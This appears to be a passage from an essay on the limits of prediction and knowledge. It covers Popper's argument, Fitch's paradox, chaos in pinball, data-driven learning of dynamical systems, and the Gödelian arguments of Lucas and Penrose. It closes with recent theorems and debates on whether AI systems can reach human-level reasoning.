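Popper wrote that his argument rules out only forecasts of social developments that the growth of knowledge may influence, and that economists, for example, can still predict what will happen under given conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he considered such conditional predictions typical of science. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats the same motions.

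People can also predict when a discovery will come, or what it will be about, without knowing its content. In 1990 the Human Genome Project set out to sequence human DNA within fifteen years. In 2003 its scientists announced that they had finished, although others did not fill the last gaps until 2022. Nobody knew the sequence in 1990, but researchers already had a method for reading DNA and mainly needed to make it faster and cheaper. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

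A forecast of the level a technology will reach is riskier because it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Predicting a plateau means claiming that no future idea will raise performance above it, and predicting endless growth means claiming that there will always be enough new ideas to keep raising it.

Matrix multiplication shows how both trends and expectations can mislead. OpenAI's proof of November 2026 put the limit on the exponent at 9/4, below 2.37, where progress had almost stopped, but above 2, which many had expected to reach. Popper accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A trend can shift or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so it cannot support a forecast by itself.

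OpenAI's proof covers every method that uses ordinary arithmetic, including those not yet invented, so relying on it doesn't require guessing at future ideas. Without a theorem or physical law of this kind, a forecast of a plateau depends on a guess about what people will discover. Popper's argument counts against stating with certainty that a plateau will or won't happen, but forecasters can still assign probabilities and track their accuracy.

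Popper came close to forecasting a limit when he wrote that the origins of life and consciousness are "at present, and perhaps for ever, beyond our scientific understanding". The biologist John Maynard Smith objected in the London Review of Books, saying he hoped to live to see the origin of life explained. He added that biologists near the end of their careers tend to call the problems they have not solved insoluble. Popper's own argument that we cannot anticipate future knowledge does not support his "for ever", because it implies that we also cannot know which questions will remain unanswered.

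### Machines that defy predictions

Popper admitted that his brief defence of the second step was not a proof. He said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Takács writes in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper derived this result in 1950 from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

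Takács illustrates the difficulty with a computer that knows all the laws of physics and has unlimited computing power. The computer faces a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. At 11:59 it must predict which one by pressing a red or a blue button. A simple circuit in the box detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb. The computer knows exactly how the circuit works, but its prediction is always wrong. The circuit makes the prediction fail in the same way that the program `contrary` makes a halting tester fail.

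Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Rummens and Cuypers hold that the trouble arises only if the predictor is in the same universe as the box, and the box receives the prediction and then does the opposite. An observer outside the universe, with no influence on the box, could predict it correctly. Victor Gijsbers argues instead that the limit is a matter of logic and follows from Turing's theorem. Takács agrees, and says that once a prediction affects its target, the two form one system that would have to predict itself.

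The box, however, is far too simple to be undecidable. Anyone who reads its circuit diagram can predict that the red bulb will light if the computer presses blue, which is the kind of conditional prediction that Popper allowed. But the computer cannot announce an unconditional prediction that comes true.

Discoveries rarely depend on defying a forecast in this way. If scientists announce that a vaccine is five years away, the announcement may even attract funding that brings the vaccine sooner. The limit on self-prediction is therefore no reason to think that research will slow down.

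### Fitch's proof that some truths are unknowable

In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that if there is a truth nobody ever knows, there is also a truth nobody can know. The idea came from Alonzo Church, who refereed an unpublished paper by Fitch in 1945.

Suppose that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, and that nobody ever knows this. Then the sentence "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true. Anyone who knew that this sentence was true would know that the number was even. But people can only know what is true, so the second half of the sentence would also be true, and nobody would ever know that the number was even. This is a contradiction, so nobody can know that the sentence is true, even though it is.

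The proof assumes only that whatever people know is true and that anyone who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B. It uses no arithmetic and no computers, so it applies to any knower, however intelligent. It is a problem for philosophers who hold that every truth can be known, because it commits them to the view that every truth is in fact known at some time.

The result hardly matters for science and technology. Unknowable truths of this kind exist only because people leave other truths unknown. Someone standing over Caesar's body could have counted the hairs and learned the number, which is the useful part of the unknowable sentence. Counting would have made the sentence as a whole false.

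The word "ever" is also essential. The sentence "The Riemann hypothesis is true, and nobody knows it" was true in 2025, so nobody could have known it then. Since the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof in November 2026, mathematicians have known that the sentence was true in 2025.

### Rescher and Deutsch on whether science can end

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *The Limits of Science* (1984) that science has no last stage. Answers bring new concepts, and new concepts raise questions that nobody could have asked before. For example, nobody could ask what an electron weighs before physicists had the idea of an electron. The list of questions is therefore never complete. Rescher also thought that nobody can show that a particular scientific question will never be answered, because this would require knowing the science of the future.

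But Rescher expected progress to become more and more expensive. Scientists study what is easiest to reach first, and then need higher energies, lower temperatures or larger instruments. He proposed that the number of first-rate results grows only as the logarithm of the total work. On a simple version of this rule, 10,000 research papers bring four such results, 100,000 bring five, and a million bring six. If scientists publish at a steady rate, each further result takes ten times as long as the one before. Progress would never stop, but it might become so slow that people living through it could not tell it from a halt.

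The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that anything the laws of physics do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. If some physical change could not be achieved whatever people knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and he thinks only a law of physics could explain it.

Deutsch also draws on Popper to explain why forecasts of decline seem more convincing than they should. People can already see the problems but not the solutions nobody has found yet. The same bias affects forecasts of a plateau.

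The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the phrase "given the right knowledge". The key to a well-designed cipher is a short string of digits, and no law of physics prevents anyone from writing it down. But without a shortcut, finding it could take longer than the age of the universe. So something can be achievable in Deutsch's sense even if nobody ever has the knowledge to achieve it.

Neither view rules out plateaus in particular technologies. Deutsch accepts that no spacecraft will travel faster than light. If Rescher's endless questions became steadily less useful to engineers, technology could level off while science continued. Both reject the idea that knowledge as a whole must stop growing, but neither says how fast it will grow.

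### Chaos and the game of pinball

Popper also argued against perfect foresight on the grounds that Laplace's demon needs to know the present state of the universe, and no measurement is perfectly precise. According to Maynard Smith, Popper asked how accurately one must know the present to predict the future to a given accuracy, and replied that there is no general answer, because a vanishingly small difference at the start can lead to an indefinitely large one later. Scientists now call systems chaotic if small differences grow exponentially.

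Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that even a machine with unlimited intelligence and computing power could do little better than humans at some tasks. Tic-tac-toe is so easy that a machine cannot improve on human play, while chaotic systems are so hard to predict that it could improve only a little. They give the example of weather simulations, which they say are fairly accurate for a few days but after about ten days do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

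In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates such a ceiling. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. A ball bounces off the disks without losing speed, and the player wants to keep it between them for as long as possible.

If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit the curved edge at slightly different places, where the edge's direction differs by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, just as turning a mirror turns the reflected light by twice the angle, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. After travelling the distance L to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five.

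After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244,140,625. An initial uncertainty of 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, about the diameter of an atom, becomes 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the centre of the next disk may miss it completely. The same calculation for other starting points shows how little extra precision helps:

| Uncertainty in the ball's starting position | Bounces before it exceeds 2 centimetres, at most |
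|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 4 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| Diameter of an atom | 12 |
| Radius of a proton | 20 |

Making the launcher a million times more precise, from a tenth of a millimetre to the diameter of an atom, lets the player predict eight more bounces. More intelligence would not help, since the rules are simple geometry and the player already knows them.

Heninger holds that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the diameter of an atom. This is too strict for a real pinball, which weighs about 80 grams. If the ball moves at a metre per second, the principle permits an uncertainty as small as roughly 10<sup>−17</sup> metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces. In practice, rough surfaces and the jiggling of atoms in the metal would make the prediction fail much sooner. The number of predictable bounces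 is limited in any case, and making the starting position ten million times more precise adds only ten.

The undecidable models in physics depend on infinite precision or endless memory, but this ceiling does not. It gets lower as the system becomes more realistic, because friction, slopes and imperfect disks add uncertainty.

Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. In London next year, July will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better at finding them than people are. In more complicated systems the statistics themselves can change unpredictably.

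They also note that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate. They consider it unsettled how much the whole brain amplifies tiny uncertainties. A commenter on their post replied that manipulators of ordinary intelligence already succeed with most people, so manipulation evidently does not require an exact forecast of someone's behaviour.

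### Steering without prediction

Some pinball players are much better than others, although none can predict a dozen bounces. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then shoot it up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. He still considers chaos a limit on their abilities, because they can't use their skill in those parts of the table.

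People cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by building roofs that keep out the rain whether or not it was forecast. Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's post considered this a reason to doubt that chaos limits a superintelligence very much. One reader suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable events.

Frequent corrections can also replace prediction. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and give the ball a small push after each bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before each correction, but it would not build up from one bounce to the next. The player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without atomic precision. Without corrections, the formula gives an error of 24 kilometres after 12 bounces, so the player would know nothing about where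 the ball was.

Sensitivity to small pushes can even be an advantage. In the early 1980s, NASA's flight engineers used small engine burns and several passes of the Moon to redirect ISEE-3, a spacecraft that had been observing the Sun, to a comet. It flew through the comet's tail in 1985. Engineers can also suppress unstable motion. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

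Steering a chaotic system also has limits. Another reader of the post pointed out that a controller who loses contact with the system soon loses control of it. An opponent who makes faster corrections can cancel the controller's pushes. Nobody can yet steer next month's weather, so the limit on predicting it still applies.

If chaos showed that a machine could not become much more capable than people, the same reasoning would show that people could not become much more capable than other animals. Humans cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead either, yet they have walked on the Moon and live through the winter in Antarctica. To show that the limit on machine capability is near the human level, one would have to show that people have already found nearly everything that can be predicted or controlled. Heninger and Johnson do not claim this, and they write that many tasks undoubtedly leave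 ample room above human performance.

### Learning a system's behaviour from data

Scientists who study oceans or brains often lack usable equations, so they try to learn how these systems behave from measurements. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024; published in Nature Communications in 2026), Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko ask when this is possible.

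Their results concern the Koopman operator, which takes any quantity one can measure in a system and gives its value one step later. Researchers use it to look for quantities that change in a simple way. For example, if a number x halves at every step, then x has the factor 1/2 and x<sup>2</sup> has the factor 1/4. A quantity with the factor λ is multiplied by λ<sup>n</sup> after n steps, so it is easy to forecast. Factors smaller than 1 describe decay, and complex factors can describe oscillations. The task is to find the spectrum, the set of all factors that some quantity follows exactly or as closely as one likes.

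Colbrook and colleagues proved that for some broad classes of systems, no method is guaranteed to converge on the right spectrum as it receives more data. These classes include continuous, reversible, area-preserving motions of a disk and smooth, reversible motions of a line segment. Methods that make random choices cannot guarantee more than a 50 per cent chance of success.

The proof uses an adversary that changes the system to make the learning method fail. At any stage the method has only finitely many measurements, so the adversary can change the system between them, keeping every measurement correct but making the spectrum very different. When further data lead the method to the new answer, the adversary changes the system again. The changes become smaller, and the successive systems converge to a single system in the class, but the method's answers for that system never converge.

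Two difficulties make this possible. On the disk, the method cannot tell when it has enough data to trust its averages, because there is no limit to how slowly they can converge. On the line segment, it cannot tell temporary behaviour from behaviour that will last. Two corresponding pieces of information remove the difficulties. One is that the system preserves area or volume, as an idealised machine without friction does. The other is a known bound on how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. The table shows how many limits a method must take, one after the other, to find the spectrum:

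| What the researcher knows about a continuous system | Successive limits needed |
|---|---|
| It preserves volume, and nearby states separate by no more than a known bound | 1 |
| Nearby states separate by no more than a known bound | 2 |
| It preserves volume | 2 |
| Nothing more | 3 |

With one limit, a researcher can keep collecting data, and the method of Colbrook and colleagues also gives an upper bound on its error. With two limits, the researcher may have to collect unlimited data about a fixed list of quantities before lengthening the list. Nobody can finish collecting that data, and there is no general rule for when it is safe to stop and lengthen the list.

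Some questions remain hard even when both pieces of information are available. For example, no method that takes a single limit can determine whether a system has an exact factor other than 1, such as a perfectly regular oscillation, though a method that takes two limits can.

The University of Cambridge describes the best possible result for unsolvable problems as "50/50". Under the theorem, every method has some system in the class on which it cannot do better than that. A method may still work well on the systems that scientists usually meet, so the figure does not mean that half of all forecasts fail. Colbrook and colleagues stress that the classes are widely studied, but a widely studied class can still include unusual systems. They also suggest that similar instability may help to explain why chatbots drift in long answers, though their theorems are not about chatbots.

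More data cannot replace the two pieces of information, because any finite set of measurements fits both systems that have these properties and systems that lack them. Researchers have to get that information from elsewhere, such as from the law of conservation of energy. Which things are unlearnable therefore depends on what people already know.

The analysis also led to better forecasts. Colbrook and colleagues applied their methods to monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. The standard technique produced many false patterns, but their error bounds identified 17 reliable ones, including a slow decline centred on the Barents and Kara Seas. They then predicted which areas would have ice up to six months ahead. Beyond one month, their forecasts were more accurate than those of both IceNet, a deep-learning system, and a leading European physical model. IceNet took over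 a day to train on a graphics processor, while their model took less than a second on a laptop. They add that chaos in the atmosphere and observation errors will still limit such forecasts, however much data becomes available.

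## Whether the theorems set humans above machines

Chaos limits prediction and Fitch's proof limits knowledge, for humans and machines alike. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem limits only machines. He thought that for every machine, there is a truth of arithmetic that the machine cannot produce but a person can. The mathematician Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

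People still use the argument against language models. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classifies it as a claim that no Turing machine can do what humans do. Guerzhoy adds that it often rests on the further idea that human thought is not the kind of process a Turing machine carries out.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The argument has five steps:

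1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system F, whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine can never produce G.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and is not that machine.
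5. The same reasoning works for any machine, so no machine can do everything a mind can do.

Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He wrote that someone who finds G scores only a "petty triumph" over one machine, and that nobody can triumph over all machines at once. Lucas replied that beating one machine at a time is enough. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine as a model of the mind and Lucas finds a sentence it cannot produce. Adding that sentence to the axioms, or adopting a rule that keeps adding such sentences forever, does not help the opponent, because each enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence.

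The mistake is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960.

Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But Lucas's argument requires the same confidence about every consistent machine, including one that reproduces all of a mathematician's reasoning. That machine's program might be many thousands of pages long, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it would ever produce a contradiction.

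Experts have missed contradictions even in short systems. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published a system that derived arithmetic from a few plausible axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction. Anyone who had applied Lucas's method to Frege's system in 1900 would have declared its Gödel sentence true and unprovable. But an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so the Gödel sentence was provable and therefore false.

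### Whether people know that they are consistent

Lucas recognised that he needed this premise and defended it. He argued that people who notice a conflict between two of their beliefs give up at least one, whereas an inconsistent system would assert anything. He also argued that people must assume they are consistent if thought is to be possible at all. Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines, which Gödel's theorem does not cover. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine.

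People who correct the contradictions they notice may still hold others, and machines can also correct themselves. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine still follows definite rules, so it must have a Gödel sentence.

That reply fails for some machines of this kind. Suppose a machine starts from Peano arithmetic and goes through all arithmetical statements in order. It provisionally accepts each one, but switches to the negation if it finds that the statement contradicts what it accepted earlier. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the machine changes its verdict on each statement only finitely many times, and its final verdicts are consistent and complete. No machine can list these final verdicts, because nobody can tell in general when a verdict is final, so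 Gödel's theorem does not apply to them.

Lucas also objected that a machine like this might accept the negation of a true Gödel sentence. Some of its final verdicts are false, but human mathematicians have no guarantee against settling on false axioms either.

### What a machine could not find out about itself

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, an essay that first appeared in 1967, works out what can be saved of Lucas's argument. Suppose that I can prove only true statements, and that some machine M meets three conditions:

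- I can prove that M's formal system contains elementary arithmetic.
- I can prove that I am able to prove everything M can.
- M can prove everything I can.

Since I prove only truths, and know that I can prove whatever M can, I can conclude that M is consistent. I know that M contains arithmetic, so I can express its consistency as an arithmetical statement and prove it. M can prove everything I can, so M also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, M is then inconsistent, which is a contradiction. So no machine meets all three conditions.

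Lucas would reject the condition that M can prove everything he can. Benacerraf points out that we can just as well reject one of the other conditions. A person may be a machine whose program is so complicated that they cannot work out which machine they are.

Benacerraf also points out that Lucas needs a machine's program to construct its Gödel sentence, so he could not do this for a sealed box that prints theorems. Lucas's opponent in the game is human and may be able to describe only fairly simple machines, so winning every round would not show that Lucas could beat every possible machine. In his rejoinder, *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) accepted that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

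### Feferman and Chalmers on Penrose

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose began with a more careful claim, that mathematicians do not find truths using any algorithm they can know to be sound. They might still use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose thought this implausible, because the algorithm would amount to a set of axioms and rules, and people could check each of them.

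The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objects that a computer simulation of a whole brain would look nothing like a simple set of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the simulation itself. Chalmers adds that if people were sound formal systems, we would expect them to be unable to establish the consistency of the system that captures their reasoning, so their inability to do so is no evidence that they are not such systems.

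*Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995) lists several technical errors in Penrose's book. One is the claim that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. Feferman's counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the axiom. But adding the statement that the whole system is consistent produces a contradiction, since that statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

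Feferman thought Penrose's case could survive these corrections. Like Penrose, he doubted that the mind is a computer, but the Gödelian argument did not strengthen his doubt. His reason was that mathematicians find proofs by insight and rules of thumb, never by going through all possible proofs in order. AI systems do not search this way either, and in 2026 they found proofs that specialists had sought for decades.

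### Penrose's second argument

Penrose had a further argument, which does not require anyone to check a complicated system for soundness. Penrose (1996) restates it roughly as follows, where "I am F" means that the formal system F captures every method of proof open to humans:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. So is the larger system F′, which consists of F and the statement "I am F".
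3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should be able to do whatever I can do on that supposition.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than the earlier versions, but thinks the contradiction comes from the premise that I know for certain that my reasoning is sound, rather than the premise that I am a machine. The first premise leads to a contradiction even if I am not a machine.

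To show this, he adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb, following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough. Gödel's method can produce a sentence B equivalent to "I do not believe B". Suppose a reasoner knows basic arithmetic, can reflect on their own beliefs, and is certain of being consistent. If they believed B, they would believe that they do not believe it, but they would also notice that they do, and so contradict themselves. Since they know this and are certain of being consistent, they conclude that they do not believe B. But that conclusion is equivalent to B, so they now believe B and have contradicted themselves.

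In an appendix, Benacerraf had derived a similar contradiction from the principle that whatever I can prove is true. He admitted that this contradiction cast doubt even on the modest result he had saved from Lucas's argument, because that result relies on the same principle.

Penrose replied that Chalmers's contradiction disappears if we consider only statements of the form "this particular computation never stops". He imagines an ideal reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this kind and no others. It can be sure that its assertions are true without contradiction, because B is not a statement of this kind. However, Penrose's argument still uses "I am F" and "F is sound", which are not statements of this kind either.

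Logicians have since tried to make that reasoning precise. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that its premises are inconsistent if the notion of truth is unrestricted. The usual restrictions either break the argument or assume something that Penrose's opponents need not grant. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* proves that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. It also describes a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of a feature that the paper calls pathological.

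### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951. According to *The Ethics of Logic*, the text survived as a manuscript and appeared in print only in 1995. Feferman quotes its main claim that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about the whole-number solutions of equations. "Absolutely" means that no proof a human could ever devise would settle them, whatever new axioms people came to accept.

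If no machine can list all the arithmetical truths that people could prove with unlimited time and no mistakes, then the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine can list them, Gödel's theorem supplies a true statement that is missing from the list, so people can never prove it. The mind could also surpass every machine and still be unable to prove some arithmetical truths. Gödel favoured the view that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not claim to have proved it.

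Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructs a formal theory of truth and provability in which Gödel's either-or statement is a theorem. The statement's weak point is its application to real people. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who found it far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine. Real mathematicians prove only finitely many theorems, and a simple program can print any finite list, so no record of what people have proved could show that they surpass all machines.

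If Gödel's second alternative is true, some problems are permanently beyond human mathematics. But a machine that listed exactly the truths people can prove could not settle them either.

### A theorem about accuracy and trust

At the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), two computer scientists presented a theorem that builds the missing premise into its definitions. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that either answer a question or abstain by returning "don't know". They define three properties:

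- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system has all three properties. Their main example is a system A that judges whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they stop on every input. In the simplest case, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. One can then write this program:

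```
godel_program():
    if A(godel_program) is "well-behaved":
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

This is the program `contrary` from the halting proof, except that the tester A may return "don't know". As before, either definite answer would be wrong, so an accurate A has to return "don't know", and the program stops. A person who assumes A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is well-behaved.

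The person's advantage comes from assuming that A is accurate, just as Lucas's argument depends on assuming that F is consistent. Lucas had to claim that people can know F is consistent, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan make the assumption that A is accurate part of their definition of trust. That trust may rest on a proof, on tests or on very little, and it may be misplaced. If A is inaccurate, the person's proof has a false premise, and the program may loop forever.

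In this simple case the person does not even need to trust A, because anyone can run the program and watch it stop. So can another computer. The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes never finish, and there the premise is essential. The program in that proof accepts as input another program P and a supposed record of A's run on P:

1. If the record is not a valid run of A, or does not end with "well-behaved", the program stops.
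2. If the record is valid and does end with "well-behaved", the program runs P on this same input and returns a different result from P's.

If A is accurate, every P that A has approved will stop, so the new program always stops too. But A can never approve the new program. If it did, someone could give the program its own text and the record of that approval, and the program would have to return a result different from the one it returns. Running the program could never show that it always stops, because there are infinitely many possible inputs.

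Another version of the theorem applies to computers with limited time. For a time limit of T steps, say a trillion, a program can use A to predict whether the program itself will run for more than T steps. If A answers yes, the program stops, and otherwise it loops for ever. If A answered yes too early, the program would stop within the limit and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore cannot answer yes until almost T steps have passed, while anyone who trusts A knows at once that the program will not stop within the limit.

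The problem remains even if A can answer with probabilities. Panigrahy and Sharan show that if A always finishes and its stated probabilities must be within 25 percentage points of the true ones, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but A always abstains on it. Developers could train a new system to recognise that program, but the same construction would produce another such program for the new system.

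These are worst cases, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their definition of human-level reasoning is also so demanding that a system that proved every open conjecture in mathematics would not meet it if it had to abstain on this one program.

### Holding people to the same definitions

Suppose that Maria never gives a wrong answer, although she sometimes says "I don't know". A colleague writes a program that prompts her to say whether it will stop. If she types "yes", it loops for ever, and if she types anything else, it stops. Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so she has to answer "I don't know". Her colleagues can prove that the program will stop because they assume that she is never wrong. An AI system given the same assumption can prove it too.

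The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the same point against Lucas in 1962, with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can consistently assert it, but that does not make them better reasoners than Lucas.

People and today's language models both make mistakes, so neither meets the definition of accuracy, and the theorem does not apply to them. Panigrahy and Sharan note that human reasoning is prone to error and say they are not arguing that humans are strictly superior. Even Lucas wrote that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and he accepted that machines surpass minds in some respects.

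Two simple programs show how little the shared limit reveals about ability. Each tests other programs by running them for up to a million steps, and returns "stops" if the tested program stops in that time and "don't know" otherwise. For each tester, there is a program written to defeat it, like `godel_program`, and the tester returns "don't know" at once when it recognises that program. Neither tester gives wrong answers. Each can run the program that defeats the other and see it stop, so both fall short if the standard is matching the other on every problem. If one tester can run programs for a billion steps, it will solve many problems that the other cannot, but it will still fail on the program written to defeat it.

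## Whether the theorems cap what AI systems can do

If Penrose's argument worked, it would put human reasoning beyond the reach of every computer. Most sceptics of today's AI claim less than that. Guerzhoy sorts their arguments into five kinds of claim about language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next:

| Kind of claim | What it means for human-level language | An argument of this kind |
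|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can produce it | Gödel's theorem shows that people outdo every machine |
| Intractable | A Turing machine can produce it, but only in an impractical amount of time | Working out which facts matter in a new situation takes too much computation |
| Unlearnable | A fast program for it exists, but a language model would need an impractical amount of data to learn it | Text alone cannot teach a model how the world works |
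| Not representable | Language models are too limited in structure to produce it, whatever the data | Models only stitch together phrases from their training text |
| Category error | Producing it is not a computation in the first place | Symbols with no connection to the world have no meaning |

Many arguments that seem to be about the limits of a system's structure are actually about what it can learn. Some limits are structural. A program that predicts each word from the previous four cannot add two long numbers, however much it is trained, because a digit of the sum can depend on digits much further back. But large neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the open question is usually whether training will find the right one. Guerzhoy also distinguishes between claiming that a task is impossible, which needs a proof, and claiming that it may be impossible, which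 is a conjecture.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the stronger claim that human-level general intelligence is mathematically impossible for machines, because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without a computer. They stress that people live in non-ergodic environments, where, roughly, averages over the past do not reveal the future. But people get by in such environments without an exact model, much as pinball players score without predicting a dozen bounces, so a machine may not need one either. Landgrebe and Smith also attribute rising test scores partly to questions that had leaked into the training data. Leaks cannot explain the 2026 proofs of open problems, because those problems had no known solutions.

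### Learning from human data

The best-known attempt at a proof concerns learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Ingenia has perfect data, access to any present or future learning method, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists.

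Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than chance. If people might show two of ten possible behaviours in a given situation, random guessing picks a human behaviour 20 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations get longer.

According to the theorem, no method can find such a program in polynomial time. The proof is a reduction from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives examples that each consist of a string x and a single bit y. Either a short, fast program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, it would solve this problem as follows:

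1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and give the examples to the learning method.
2. Run the method many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
3. If the best program does clearly better than chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise conclude that none does.

Ingenia's method therefore cannot exist if NP-hard problems are intractable even for programs that make random choices, as most theorists believe. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that fails even this low standard.

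Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the first step. A method that learns from human behaviour need not work on Hirahara's examples, which have nothing to do with people. The proof covers only methods that can learn from every kind of data a fast program could generate, and computer scientists have long known that some of these data cannot be learned. For instance, if a cryptographic function produced each y, a short program could compute it, but no learner could feasibly work out the pattern.

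Human behaviour has much more structure. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. Guerzhoy points out that the proof would also work with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in place of human behaviour, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would even imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proofs about protein folding on a grid have the same limitation, since they concern the hardest chains and not the ones found in cells.

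Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one because its conditions are ideal, so the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. But they also make Ingenia's task harder in one respect, by requiring a method that works on arbitrary data. They do restrict the data to what a fast program can generate, but cryptographic functions meet that restriction too.

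Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy replies that the training data might then include their working or the algorithm's code, which would make the algorithm easier to learn. A successful repair would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that such behaviour is hard to learn. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for psychologists, repeats the original conclusion but offers no such description. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable.

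Existing models also seem to meet the standard they supposedly fail, since they predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may succeed for trivially simple situations, but some models already accept prompts of a million tokens (words or parts of words).

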